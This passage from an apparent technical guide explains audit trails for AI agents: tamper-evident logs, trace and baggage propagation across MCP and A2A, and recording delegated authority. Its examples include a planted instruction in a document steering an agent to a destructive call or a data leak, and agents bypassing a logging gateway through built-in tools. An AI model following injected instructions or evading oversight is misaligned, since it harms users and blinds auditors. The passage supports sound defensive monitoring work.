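Like a signature, a receipt doesn't make a quote true. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can register false statements, or only some of the statements they sign. They advise recipients not to accept a statement unless they can find a receipt from a service they trust. If Ana's firm refused to pay any quote without a receipt, the supplier would have a good reason to register its quotes, but this rule would give it no reason to register a message it preferred to hide.

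SCITT is further along than most proposals for agent logs. In late November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed the architecture as a Proposed Standard, published in June. A specification for the service's programming interface was in the final editing queue, and the IETF's steering group was due to consider an additional receipt format on 17 December. But the use cases in the published architecture concern software supply chains. The page also listed more than a dozen drafts by individuals that adapt SCITT to AI agents, none of which the working group had adopted. One of them, on payments by agents, had already been discontinued.

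### What each layer detects and costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested several of these methods together. Their recorder stores eight kinds of information about each event, including the proposed action, any human approval, the result and the agent that delegated the task. It links the events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree after every 100 events. It then computes a 32-byte hash that covers the tree and the previous batch, and publishes it on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain.

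The experiment compared five configurations, each adding one layer to the last. It then applied four attacks, each at ten positions, to a log of 10,000 artificial events: editing an event, deleting one, swapping the order of events, and creating a fork, which is a second version of the history to show to someone else.

| Configuration | Edits and deletions detected | Reorderings detected | Forks detected | Median time per event | Bytes per event |
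|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.3 µs | 272 |
| Structured fields added | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 µs | 476 |
| Hash chain added | 90% | 100% | 0% | 48.2 µs | 477 |
| Merkle trees added | 100% | 100% | 0% | 48.8 µs | 512 |
| Blockchain added | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.6 µs | 512 |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions of the last event, because each entry contained only the hash of the entry before it and nothing followed the last one. The Merkle tree caught these changes because the recorder had already included the event's hash in a completed batch. This assumes that the attacker leaves the batch's root alone. An attacker who rewrote the events, the tree and the root together would produce a consistent log, much like the forks, which only the blockchain exposed. The researchers also say that detecting a truncated log after an attacker has taken over the machine requires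 a copy elsewhere. The perfect scores therefore apply only to the attacks they simulated and depend on the evidence they assumed would survive. The tests produced no false alarms, but the researchers ran each one only once.

The complete system added little overhead, about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event compared with the plain log. The paper's abstract describes 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event as additions, but its measurements show that these are totals. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder prepared a blockchain transaction after every hundredth event, which a real system could do in the background. Five recordings of real coding agents showed a similar pattern, but they contained only 38 events in total.

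Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The researchers estimated these costs from assumed prices and the computing work they measured in 100 transactions on a test network. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave recent events unprotected for up to 100 seconds. Batches of ten would reduce this to ten seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

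The researchers also used the logs to investigate three invented incidents. In one, a malicious instruction in a document led an agent to make a destructive call. A text search for the safety check on that call returned 79 entries, and one for delegations returned 13, but only one entry in each set was relevant. Searching the structured fields returned only the relevant entry in both cases. In another incident, an agent acted on a live system instead of a test system. The text search returned one relevant and one irrelevant entry, while the structured search returned only the relevant one. These improvements came from better-organised fields, not from the hash chain, Merkle trees or blockchain.

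The remaining incident was a dispute between two organisations, like the one between Ana's firm and its supplier. All five configurations contained enough information to settle it, but only the one with a blockchain let a neutral outsider verify the log without trusting either side. The experiment did not include a transparency log or any other outside witness, so this result does not show that a blockchain is needed.

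### Where to keep the latest hash

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare such alternatives theoretically. One is a timestamping authority, an outside service that signs a hash together with the time it received the hash. *NovaFabric* uses this method alongside a Merkle tree.

| Where the evidence is anchored | What the parties have to trust | What they must agree on beforehand | Does the evidence survive if the operator fails? |
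|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | The operator of the log | Not applicable | No |
| In a signed digest | The signing key | Whose key to accept | If someone else has received it |
| In a transparency log | The log's operator | Which log to use | If others hold copies |
| With a timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority to use | If others hold copies |
| On a public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running | Nothing, according to the paper | The published hash does |

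The last row's claim about agreement depends on the supplier knowing which blockchain account belongs to Ana's firm. Otherwise, the firm could keep a second set of hashes under another account. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that the firm publish its account in a signed document. The supplier would also need the record and its inclusion proof, which are not on the blockchain. If the firm lost or withheld them, the published hash would show only that some log had existed.

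A blockchain is most useful when the parties have no earlier relationship and cannot agree on a witness. The researchers say a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for companies that already have a contract. Ana's firm and its supplier could choose one when they agree on their terms of trade.

### Events that nobody logged

All these methods protect only records that have already been written. Suppose P sent the supplier an extra €900 and no recorder captured the payment. The four records, their hashes, the copy of h_4 and any receipt from a transparency log would be the same as if P had made only the calls in its log, so an auditor could not detect the payment from any check on them.

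Zhao uses this argument to prove that signatures, hash chains and outside copies of a firm's own entries cannot establish that its agent obeyed a rule. They can still help show that the agent broke one. For example, if the log contains an authenticated payment that a complete list of Ana's permissions doesn't cover, the payment was unauthorised. Zhao notes that the IETF draft that replaced the one by Kasselman and colleagues requires tamper-evident logs. A firm could meet that requirement and still leave out the €900.

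In the aider experiment by Dai and colleagues, the hash chain missed every falsification, whereas a log kept outside the program caught them all. Kodathala tested two agent runtimes with their built-in tools still switched on alongside the gateway. The model used the built-in tools to carry out the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway, so the action would have been missing from a chain that was still valid.

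Kodathala's strongest remedy is to keep passwords and access keys only on the gateway. If P can log in to the payment service only through the gateway, it has much less chance of making an unrecorded payment. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest adding attestation, which would let an outsider check that the gateway was running unmodified software, but they have not built this. Both measures make omissions harder by controlling how the agent can act, but a missing record still doesn't prove that nothing happened.

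The best solution is for both sides of a call to keep independent records. If P logs every request it sends and the supplier logs every request it receives, a request that appears only in the supplier's log suggests that the buyer left it out. P would need to sign its requests, because otherwise the supplier might have invented the extra one. Both firms would also need to give their latest hashes to each other or to an outsider before any dispute began. Otherwise, either could change its log after learning what was in the other's.

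For payments, a bank statement is even better than the supplier's log. It covers every payment from the account, whoever received the money, so it would reveal the extra €900 even if the buyer and supplier had both left it out. But it covers only that account, so if P also had access to a company credit card, the auditor would need to know about the card and obtain its statement too. Similarly, Zhao's condition for clearing an agent requires independent records that would have shown any violation.

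Two records can agree and still be wrong. If the payment tool copies its entries from P's runtime, it will repeat the runtime's omissions. Both firms may also want to hide something. If the person who configured P had arranged with the supplier to reveal Ana's €5,000 ceiling, the message might be missing from both firms' logs, and no bank statement would show it. Records can also disagree without any dishonesty, because a request can leave P and get lost before it reaches S. Some actions can be recorded by only one firm. If R reads a confidential price list on its own firm's computer, the supplier has nothing to record, and the firm has to rely on whatever its own machines captured.

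## How do trace identifiers and baggage travel from agent to agent?

A hash chain can show that P's log is intact, but not which entries belong to Ana's order and which to Ben's. Telling them apart requires a shared identifier, and web services already have a standard for one. The World Wide Web Consortium's *Trace Context* (2021) defines an HTTP header called traceparent, which identifies a trace and the operation that sent the request. A separate header, baggage, carries any other values developers want to pass along.

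### Reading the two headers

Suppose P asks R to research prices for Ana's order and sends these headers:

```
traceparent: 00-a3f1c09b7d5e42688c1e6f02b94d7a10-1a1a1a1a1a1a1a1a-01
baggage: order.id=4471,limit_eur=5000
```

Hyphens separate the four fields of the traceparent:

| Field | Value | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| version | 00 | 1 byte | The format of the header |
| trace-id | a3f1...7a10 | 16 bytes | The trace that began with Ana's request |
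| parent-id | 1a1a1a1a1a1a1a1a | 8 bytes | The operation in P that sent this request |
| trace-flags | 01 | 1 byte | Whether P may have recorded the operation |

Each byte takes two hexadecimal digits, so the whole value has 55 characters. W3C recommends random trace-ids, which make two traces very unlikely to share one. The parent-id in this example repeats a pair of digits only to make it easier to follow. The current version defines only one flag in the last field, called sampled. A candidate for the next version, which kalyanaj (2023) announced for the W3C group, adds a flag showing that at least the last seven bytes of the trace-id are random.

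Traceparent has a companion header, tracestate, where tracing vendors can store their own data. It holds at most 32 entries, and W3C asks vendors to pass on at least 512 characters of it.

The baggage header above has two entries, each with a name, an equals sign and a value. A developer at Ana's firm chose both names, and the standard doesn't define them. The developer included the order number to make Ana's order easy to find, and made the mistake of including her limit so that the payment tool could see it without looking it up.

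### From P to R to a tool

Tracing libraries usually handle these headers. Many come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose software produces traces, measurements and logs. When P's request arrives, the library in R does three things:

1. It extracts the trace-id, parent-id, flags and baggage from the headers.
2. It creates a span for R's work, with the same trace-id, a new span ID and P's operation as the parent. This is called a child span.
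3. When R calls a price-search tool, the library creates another span for the call and injects its ID into the outgoing headers.

The tool therefore receives the same trace-id and baggage, but a different parent-id:

```
traceparent: 00-a3f1c09b7d5e42688c1e6f02b94d7a10-3c3c3c3c3c3c3c3c-01
baggage: order.id=4471,limit_eur=5000
```

The tool's library repeats the process. Each component sends its finished spans to a trace store, which uses the parent IDs to assemble them into a tree:

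| Operation | Recorded by | Span ID | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask R for prices | P | 1a1a... | P's span for the whole order |
| Research prices | R | 2b2b... | 1a1a... |
| Call the price tool | R | 3c3c... | 2b2b... |
| Search for the part | Price tool | 4d4d... | 3c3c... |

When P later calls the payment tool with the same trace-id, the finance department can tell that the €4,800 belonged to Ana's order, even if P paid for Ben's part in the same second. The links depend on P's runtime keeping the two orders' contexts apart, but not on the machines' clocks agreeing.

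The order number won't necessarily appear in any of these spans. Baggage is independent of tracing, and a service can use it without recording traces at all. The header delivers order.id to the price tool, but the value becomes a searchable attribute of the tool's span only if some code copies it there. In Python, with OpenTelemetry's library, that takes one line:

```
span.set_attribute("order.id", baggage.get_baggage("order.id"))
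```

Without this line, the order number could pass through every service and a search of the firm's traces for order 4471 would still find nothing. Copying everything is also a problem, because customer data in the baggage would end up in the trace store, where many developers can read it.

### How much baggage a request can carry

W3C's *Propagation format for distributed context* (2024) requires platforms to pass on all baggage that has at most 64 entries and 8,192 bytes in total. If the baggage exceeds either limit, a platform may drop entries of its choice until the baggage meets both. The example has two entries and 28 bytes, well within the limits.

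Older guides may give different limits. W3C's *Propagation format for distributed trace context* (2022), an early draft, set maximums of 180 entries, 4,096 bytes per entry and 8,192 bytes overall. The current grammar still permits 180 entries, so a platform could receive a valid header with 180 entries and discard 116 of them.

The Baggage specification is also less settled than Trace Context, which is a W3C Recommendation. In July 2026, W3C's site still listed Baggage as a Candidate Recommendation Snapshot dated 30 May 2024. That status means the text has been widely reviewed, but it doesn't imply that W3C or its members endorse it. In its transition request, the working group said it planned to apply for Recommendation status in August 2024.

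### Tools that do not use HTTP headers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which defines the messages between an agent's software and a server that offers tools. The two may communicate over HTTP, but they may also run on one machine and exchange text directly, with no HTTP headers to carry trace context. Even over HTTP, one connection can carry unrelated requests. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) tells servers not to treat a connection as a conversation, so P could use one connection for both Ana's order and Ben's. Each message therefore needs its own trace context.

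SEP-414, a proposal that the Model Context Protocol project has accepted as final, puts the three W3C keys in a message's \_meta field. R's call to the price tool might then look like this, leaving out the protocol version and other compulsory fields:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_prices",
    "arguments": {"part": "pump seal"},
    "_meta": {
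      "traceparent": "00-a3f1c09b7d5e42688c1e6f02b94d7a10-3c3c3c3c3c3c3c3c-01",
      "baggage": "order.id=4471,limit_eur=5000"
    }
  }
}
```

Protocol-level names in this field normally start with a prefix such as io.modelcontextprotocol/. SEP-414 makes an exception for traceparent, tracestate and baggage because several libraries already used the plain names. If only some had added the prefix, a server could have missed the identifier and broken the trace. The 28 July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) lists SEP-414 as a minor change. It also begins to phase out MCP's own logging feature, with OpenTelemetry as one suggested replacement.

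The Model Context Protocol (2026) fixes the format of three keys that should let a trace follow a tool call from the application where it starts, through the MCP server, to whatever the server calls next. The specification doesn't require anyone to send the keys, so this will work only where the software takes part. Adrian Cole has proposed reserving the same keys in the Agent Client Protocol, so that the same tracing tools would work with both protocols.

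P might contact the supplier through another protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), which carries messages between agents. AGNTCY, a Linux Foundation project that builds infrastructure for connecting agents, has added tracing to A2A's Python library. Outshift by Cisco explains that the code creates a span called a2a.send_message and passes the trace context to the other agent in HTTP headers. It also puts a session identifier in the baggage, under the name "execution." followed by the traceparent.

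That name could cause trouble in longer chains. The traceparent changes at each step, so if S forwards the baggage to another agent, that agent can't find the entry by looking for the traceparent it received. S would have to add an entry under the new name. Outshift lists header size, delay and the security of the session identifier as possible problems.

### OpenTelemetry's names for agent operations

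Trace Context links spans together but doesn't determine what they contain. If P's software labels an operation "start_helper" and R's labels a similar one "run_agent", an investigator has to know both names. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions are meant to prevent this by prescribing names for common operations and their attributes.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines create_agent for creating an agent, invoke_agent for calling one, and execute_tool for calling a tool. P's call to R would appear as a span named "invoke_agent R". The span's kind is CLIENT if R normally runs as a separate process or remote service, and can be INTERNAL if R runs in the same process as P. An investigator who finds a CLIENT span should look for a matching span from the called agent's side.

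Every invoke_agent span must record the operation's name and the model provider. It should also include the agent's name, identifier and version where available, along with the conversation's identifier. The conventions recommend recording how many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) the call used, but leave out the messages unless the operator opts in. By default, then, the finance department could see that P called R and how much text the model processed, but not what P asked.

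These names are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in five successive releases. One release replaced the attribute gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name, and a later one split invoke_agent into separate definitions for remote and in-process calls. To avoid breaking existing systems, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* specifies that older instrumentation should keep its old names by default and offer the new ones as an option. P could therefore use the old name and R the new one for the same attribute within one trace, and a search for the new name would miss P's spans without warning.

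In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's pages listed the conventions' status as "Development". The project then moved them to a separate repository, according to its *Moved* notice. Wang (2026) reports that, as of 21 August, the new repository still marked them as in development and had no official release. Fngi's *Day 29｜展望* (2026) described them as not yet stable on 8 October. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), published on 12 November, describes agents that write tracing code to fit the conventions, which is evidence of active work but not of a stable release. A firm that wants to rely on the names should check the repository first and record which version each component uses.

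### Where the trail breaks

Tracing libraries normally keep the current context in memory, attached to the running task. Suppose P puts a research job on a queue and R collects it ten minutes later on another machine. The context reaches R only if P's code stored it in the queued message. Otherwise R's library finds no traceparent and starts a new trace, following W3C's processing rules. Neither trace contains an error, but Ana's seems to end at the queue and R's seems to start without a request.

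Context can also disappear inside a single program when one task hands work to another in the background. In Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation* handles this by wrapping each item with its trace context as it passes between tasks. If a worker keeps the context from its previous job, Ben's research would appear in Ana's trace. This is worse than a missing link because a false link can look entirely normal, while someone who expects R's spans can see that they are missing.

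W3C's Trace Context covers only HTTP and leaves other protocols to other specifications, which may be less mature. The 2022 baggage draft included plans for versions for AMQP and MQTT, which message queues commonly use. Firms that use a queue should test whether it passes on both identifiers and baggage intact.

The gap a tool without tracing code leaves in a trace depends on what it does with the headers. If the price tool forwards them unchanged to a catalogue service, the catalogue's span has R's call as its parent, and the tool doesn't appear in the tree. If the tool drops them, the catalogue starts an unrelated trace.

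Installing an MCP library that supports SEP-414 does not guarantee a trace either. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* documentation, the official Ruby library delivers the three keys unchanged, but developers must connect them to their tracing software. Kludex (2026) added tracing to the Python library, which inserts traceparent and tracestate into outgoing requests but records no spans unless the user also sets up OpenTelemetry's recording software. Strands Agents had to modify private code in version 1 of the Python package to continue traces on the server side. Those modifications don't apply to version 2, which passes on the context itself.

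Sampling also breaks up traces. Suppose P, R and the price tool each independently keep one trace in ten at random. All three will keep Ana's trace only one time in a thousand. About 27% of traces will have spans from at least one component in the store, and almost all of these traces will be incomplete. The sampled flag reduces this problem, since R and the tool can follow P's decision. All three components could also decide from the trace-id, for example by keeping every trace whose random ID falls below an agreed threshold, so that one trace in ten would be complete.

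W3C treats the flag as a recommendation because the caller may be malicious, have a bug or send more requests than the recipient has the capacity to record. Even if every recipient followed the flag, nine in ten traces would be lost. The payment's audit record should therefore contain the trace-id, since that record is exempt from sampling.

Baggage can be lost while the trace stays intact. If several agents add entries and the total passes 64, a platform may drop order.id and keep a trivial entry. A badly formatted header can also cause order.id to be lost. HexDocs' *Otel.Propagator.TextMap.Baggage*, which documents a library that follows OpenTelemetry's specification, states that the code must not raise an error when it fails to read baggage. This is sensible because unreadable baggage should not stop a purchase, but it means order.id could be lost without anyone noticing.

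If a connection breaks during an MCP call, the client has to send the call again under a new request ID, so one intended payment may appear as two tool calls. A shared trace-id would link both calls to Ana's order but would not show whether the payment went through twice.

### Leaks and forgeries

Unless someone configures it otherwise, a tracing library may inject the same baggage into every outgoing request, including P's request to the supplier. S would then receive limit_eur=5000 in a header, even if P's message asked only for the price of the part. The supplier could read Ana's ceiling there and quote €4,800 accordingly. Anyone who later read only the message would conclude that P had kept the ceiling secret. To find out whether it had been sent, the finance department would need a log of the complete request, including its headers.

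W3C advises application owners to keep confidential information out of baggage or to keep baggage out of requests that leave the trust domain. The 2022 draft was stricter, stating that systems "MUST ensure" baggage did not leak beyond trust boundaries. Under the current text, applications should remove private information themselves. Because the baggage header has a standard name, a gateway can easily find and remove it. But with MCP, the baggage is inside the message, so a gateway that checks only HTTP headers will let it through.

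Trace identifiers reveal less, but if P sends the supplier two requests with the same trace-id, the supplier can infer that they belong to one transaction. W3C considers this risk theoretical rather than practical, though it allows services to start a new trace at the boundary. It forbids vendors from putting personal data in traceparent or tracestate but not in baggage, and its own baggage examples include a user's name.

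These headers are not signed. An encrypted connection can stop outsiders from changing them in transit, but every service that handles the request can read and rewrite them, and W3C explicitly permits changes to baggage. If R's software changed limit_eur from 5000 to 9000 before calling the next service, that service could not detect the change from the header. The language model doesn't usually write headers itself, but an agent that can run its own code or send arbitrary web requests could set them to any value.

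Outsiders can also add false spans to a trace. Suppose the supplier saves the trace-id from P's request and later uses it in an unrelated call to a public service at Ana's firm. If the service accepts the identifier, its span will join Ana's trace. W3C warns that attackers can reuse trace-ids to make monitoring data useless, or set the sampled flag on a flood of requests to run up the target's costs. It suggests treating authenticated and unauthenticated callers differently and limiting how much data a service records. A trace-id in the supplier's log is a useful lead, but anyone who has seen the identifier can copy it.

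### Should a service make decisions based on baggage?

Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking* proposes putting two identifiers in baggage: user.id for the person who delegated authority, and agent.id for the agent doing the work. The project concerns agents that run on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software across many machines. According to the proposal, services need these identifiers for "runtime decisions (authorization, rate limiting)". The proposal uses baggage rather than tracestate because tracestate is for tracing vendors' data.

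Sharma (2026), in *Identity Propagation Context for Multi-Hop Delegation in OAuth 2.0 Environments*, takes the opposite view and calls baggage "not suitable for enforcement" because it is unsigned. This individual Internet-Draft, which expires on 24 January 2027, proposes a signed alternative. Sharma also advises against using an externally visible trace-id as the identifier of a signed identity record, since anyone with access to the traces could then link the trace to the record.

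Neither document tests its position, but the objection to unsigned baggage is strong when a service uses that baggage to decide whether to allow a payment. If the payment tool accepts user.id=ana as proof of identity, any component that can reach the tool can spend Ana's money by adding that entry. MCP's specification has no equivalent warning about baggage, but it makes a similar point about the names that clients and servers give themselves. Nobody verifies those names, so the specification recommends using them for display, logging and debugging but not for security decisions.

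The Kubernetes proposal may be safer in practice than its wording suggests. In its sample trace, an agent asks to delete a customer's data, and the request contains an authorization token as well as a traceparent. A gateway could verify the token, delete any incoming baggage and write user.id itself. Services behind the gateway could then rely on the value as far as they trust every component in between. But the proposal doesn't specify these steps, and a firm that copied only the baggage part would have no protection. Rate limiting is a more reasonable use of user.id, because forging it would let someone exceed a quota or use up Ana's, but not pay a supplier.

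The proposal is more useful for recording decisions. The gateway creates a separate span for each rule it checks, showing the rule's name, whether it matched and what it would do. In the sample, two rules that could have allowed the deletion fail to match, so a default rule refuses the request. An investigator can see that the gateway refused and why.

The samples contain errors that would matter in an investigation. The proposal says the default rule's span should record "deny", but the sample shows "allow". The sample parent-ids have 8 hexadecimal digits instead of the required 16, so a service that follows W3C's rules would reject the traceparent and start a new trace. The samples also use the old attribute name gen_ai.system.

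Ana's firm would be safest keeping order.id in the baggage as a search label, removing limit_eur, and having the payment tool get the limit from a source it can verify. Even a genuine user.id would only name Ana, without showing that she had allowed this payment.

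## Can a trace show on whose authority an action was taken?

Ana might have two orders open with P at once: the part for up to €5,000 and a laptop for up to €1,500. The entry user.id=ana would be correct for both payments, so it wouldn't show which permission P was using. A trace would help only if each order stayed in one trace and no trace contained work for two orders. Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that it can be impossible to tell from ordinary logs and traces which permission an agent used. They propose recording the grant with every call.

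### Authority and causality

A trace records causality, meaning which operation led to which, and this may not match who authorized each operation. If the supplier's quote arrives a day after P asks for it, through a message queue that drops the traceparent, P's payment starts a new trace even though Ana's grant covers both the request and the payment. If P instead pays all approved orders in one batch each evening, Ana's and Ben's payments share a trace but rest on different grants. Mishra and Sharad call both cases authority–causality divergence.

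Retries can cause the same problem. Kube Agentic Networking recommends linking retries with a common trace ID. If the payment tool rejects P's first attempt because Ana's limit is €4,000, and P tries again after she raises it, both attempts have the same trace ID even though Ana permitted only the second.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes a graph of who passed authority to whom from a graph of where information came from and where it can flow. If the first graph is incomplete, the firm has calls with valid credentials that nobody can connect to a task a person approved, which the review calls an attribution gap. The review considers such calls more dangerous than calls without credentials, because they pass every formal check. It cites a 2026 survey by the company Strata and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which only 28% of organisations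 could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. A firm that could do this in most of its environments, but not all, would not be counted in the 28%.

### Two histories that leave the same log

Mishra and Sharad's proof uses five objects:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E | The recorded events | P's request for a quote, P's payment |
| R_causal | Pairs of events in which one led to the other | P's order-handling operation led to the payment |
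| attr | The recorded details of each event, such as actor, action, resource, outcome and time | P paid the supplier at 14:03:22 |
| D | The delegations | Ana's grant for the part, Ben's grant for his order |
| R_auth | Pairs (d, e) in which event e ran under delegation d | The payment ran under Ana's grant |

Mishra and Sharad assume that standard logs contain only the first three. R_auth exists, because each event did run under some grant, but nobody recorded it. They express this as a function from what happened to what an investigator can see:

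```
F(E, R_causal, attr, D, R_auth) = (E, R_causal, attr)
```

Their proposition is that R_auth is non-identifiable: different versions of R_auth can produce the same log, so nobody can work back from the log to a single version. The proof is short:

1. Take at least two events, with any causal links and details, and two delegations, d1 and d2.
2. Choose two different sets of events, S and S'. Each must contain at least one event but not all of them.
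3. In one possible history, the events in S ran under d1 and the rest under d2. In another, the events in S' ran under d1 and the rest under d2.
4. Because S and S' differ, at least one event ran under d1 in one history and under d2 in the other. The two versions of R_auth are therefore different.
5. F ignores R_auth, so both histories produce the same log.

Any method of analysis receives the same input in both cases, so no method can reliably tell them apart. Better software or a more capable language model would not help without additional evidence.

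The paper illustrates this with five events in Google Docs and the messaging service Slack. The same agent performed all five for the same user within a short time:

| Event | Action | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | Read document D1 | T1 |
| e2 | Search the #sales channel | T2 |
| e3 | Read document D2 | T3 |
| e4 | Post "draft summary" in #sales | T4 |
| e5 | Write a report | T5 |

Grouping the five events by time gives one task. Grouping them by tool gives two tasks, {e1, e3, e5} in Docs and {e2, e4} in Slack, and grouping them by trace gives five. There are 52 ways to divide five events into groups.

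The same five entries could come from different pairs of tasks, which matters if D1 is confidential. The user might have asked the agent to write a report from D1 and D2, and separately to post a summary of the #sales channel. Or the user might have asked it to read D1, search the channel and post a summary there, and separately to write a report from D2. Only in the second case did the agent read the confidential document and post to the channel as part of the same task.

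An earlier six-event example in the paper fails as printed because grouping its events by trace gives the same sets as grouping them by tool. The general proof doesn't depend on it.

### What real logs record about delegation

The proposition follows almost immediately from its assumption that no recorded detail encodes the delegation. In practice, the details often make some histories much less likely than others. If P paid the shop that sells the laptop, P was probably not using Ana's permission to buy the part. An investigator can therefore have good reasons to prefer one history, even though the proof rules out certainty.

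Some logs also record part of the missing relation. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes entries that name the person who started the activity and, where an agent session produced the event, the identifier of that session. CloudTrail, the service that logs activity in Amazon's cloud, has several relevant fields, all of them optional. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* explains what they contain:

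| Field | What it identifies | Why it may not identify the grant |
|---|---|---|
| agent_session_id (GitHub) | The agent session that produced the event | A grant may need several sessions, or a session may serve several grants |
| onBehalfOf (AWS) | The user for whom someone made the call | Ana's two orders have the same user |
| sourceIdentity (AWS) | The original user behind a temporary role | Ana's two orders have the same user |
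| credentialId (AWS) | The credential used, if it was a bearer token | P may use one credential for both orders, or renew it during one of them |
| invokedByDelegate (AWS) | The account of an outside provider with temporary delegated access | The provider may hold several grants |

A firm could make one of these fields sufficient by starting a new agent session for every grant and using that session for nothing else. The session identifier then corresponds to exactly one grant, and the proposition no longer applies to that log. The same is true of the audit record for Ana's payment, which names the token tok-ana-001, if the authorization server issues a separate token for each order.

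A log's owner can therefore test whether it has this problem. Ana's firm could look for two believable assignments of grants that would produce identical entries. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), which proposes an architecture for systems of agents, makes the point more cautiously than Mishra and Sharad do, saying that standard logs and traces "may be structurally insufficient" for reconstructing what happened under a delegation.

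### Why a bare identifier is not enough

A simple fix would be to add an entry such as delegation_id=del-ana-part to the baggage that already travels with P's requests. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* would also carry its delegation record over existing trace and baggage mechanisms. But W3C's baggage format doesn't define delegation_id, so the firm would have to decide several things itself.

One question is who may issue the identifier. If P can invent the value, a faulty or compromised P can attribute its actions to any grant. AWS's sourceIdentity has a similar weakness. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that AWS does not control the value and that customers must control how users or identity systems supply it.

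The identifier also has to belong to a particular person or service. Anyone could have chosen the string del-ana-part, so the name in it doesn't show that it refers to Ana. When Ana gives her permission, the firm needs to record the connection between the identifier and her authenticated account. It must also never reuse the identifier for another grant, because a search for Ana's order would then return someone else's actions.

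P can also pass on part of its authority, for example by giving R permission to search but not to pay. R's permission is a new, narrower grant. If that grant gets its own identifier with no link to Ana's, a search of the log for her order will miss everything R did. If R uses P's identifier instead, the search will find R's work, but the log won't show that R had less authority than P.

A missing value is ambiguous. The call might have needed no delegation, as with routine maintenance, a service might have dropped the baggage, or P might have acted without permission. AWS notes that CloudTrail does not capture the source identity in some cases involving AWS's own services, so even in a well-documented system, a user may have been involved when the field is empty.

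### The gateway and its event model

Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway that records every call in a shared format, the Common Information Model (CIM). The gateway can be a separate proxy, a library inside the agent's software or part of a tool. It does four things:

1. It creates or checks an identifier for each delegation and binds it to an authenticated person or service and a time of issue.
2. It attaches the identifier to every later call made under that delegation, including calls by other agents.
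3. It translates each tool's own terms into a small set of verbs. For example, get, download and readFile all become "read".
4. If a call arrives without a delegation, it marks the event as unbound or unknown, so that the gap is visible.

An event for Ana's payment might look like this:

```
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T14:03:22Z",
  "event_id": "evt-204",
  "delegation_id": "del-ana-part",
  "principal": {"user_id": "ana"},
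  "agent": {"agent_id": "agent-p"},
  "tool": {"name": "payments"},
  "action": {"semantic": "invoke", "outcome": "success"},
  "trace": {"trace_id": "a3f1c09b7d5e42688c1e6f02b94d7a10"}
}
```

This model requires a delegation_id but not a trace-id. R's searches would have their own delegation_id and a delegation_parent_id of del-ana-part. The finance department could then look up everything done under Ana's grant and all grants derived from it, even if R's work was in a different trace.

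PROV, a W3C vocabulary for describing where things came from, can express a similar chain with its actedOnBehalfOf relation: R acted on behalf of P, and P acted on behalf of Ana. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* equates reconstructing the delegation chain with following these links. But the links connect agents and people, not grants, so Ana's order for the part and her order for the laptop would have the same chain unless the recorder also tied each link to a particular activity.

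To measure how well a log preserves such chains, Nian and colleagues define attribution completeness as the fraction of actions whose full chain an investigator can recover. If Ana's firm could trace eight of P and R's ten calls back to her, the score would be 0.8. A second measure, the average depth of the recovered chains, would show whether the log had preserved R's links as well as P's.

### What the event does not settle

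The event connects the payment to Ana's grant, but it doesn't show that the grant allowed €4,800. CIM's minimal format has no field for the amount, the spending limit or the expiry date. The finance department would still need the terms of the grant and the audit record of the payment.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for building governance rules into agent systems, logs more of this with each call. Its entries record the chain of people and agents, which agent planned the action and which carried it out, and the authority that everyone in the chain shared at the time. They also list the constraints the system checked and the results. These entries would show whether P was within Ana's limit when it paid. They might not distinguish two of her orders with identical terms, so a delegation identifier would still be useful.

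The gateway also needs to be told which grant each call belongs to. It can authenticate P and check that Ana and Ben both issued valid grants. But if P handles both orders over one connection, the gateway can't determine which order the model was working on. P's software could attach Ben's identifier to Ana's payment by mistake. Mishra and Sharad suggest flagging any identifier that appears with two different people, but this would not catch the mistake if the event named both Ben and his grant. Ana's firm could reduce the risk by running a separate instance of P for each grant and having the gateway identify the instance from its connection.

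A correct identifier doesn't show that Ana wanted the action. Suppose a malicious instruction hidden in quote.pdf leads P to send a confidential price list to an outsider. CIM records the disclosure under Ana's delegation, because P was using her authority at the time. Mishra and Sharad explicitly leave intent out of the model.

One proposed method finds actions that deserve a closer look. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads a sales spreadsheet and searches customer records, then opens a table of employees' pay and shares details in a widely read Slack channel. A program could compare the types of resources and actions with those from the start of the task. If the agent began to use more sensitive data or share it more widely, and the log contained no new approval, the program would flag the delegation. Someone would then need to investigate,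 because an honest agent might have a good reason to change course.

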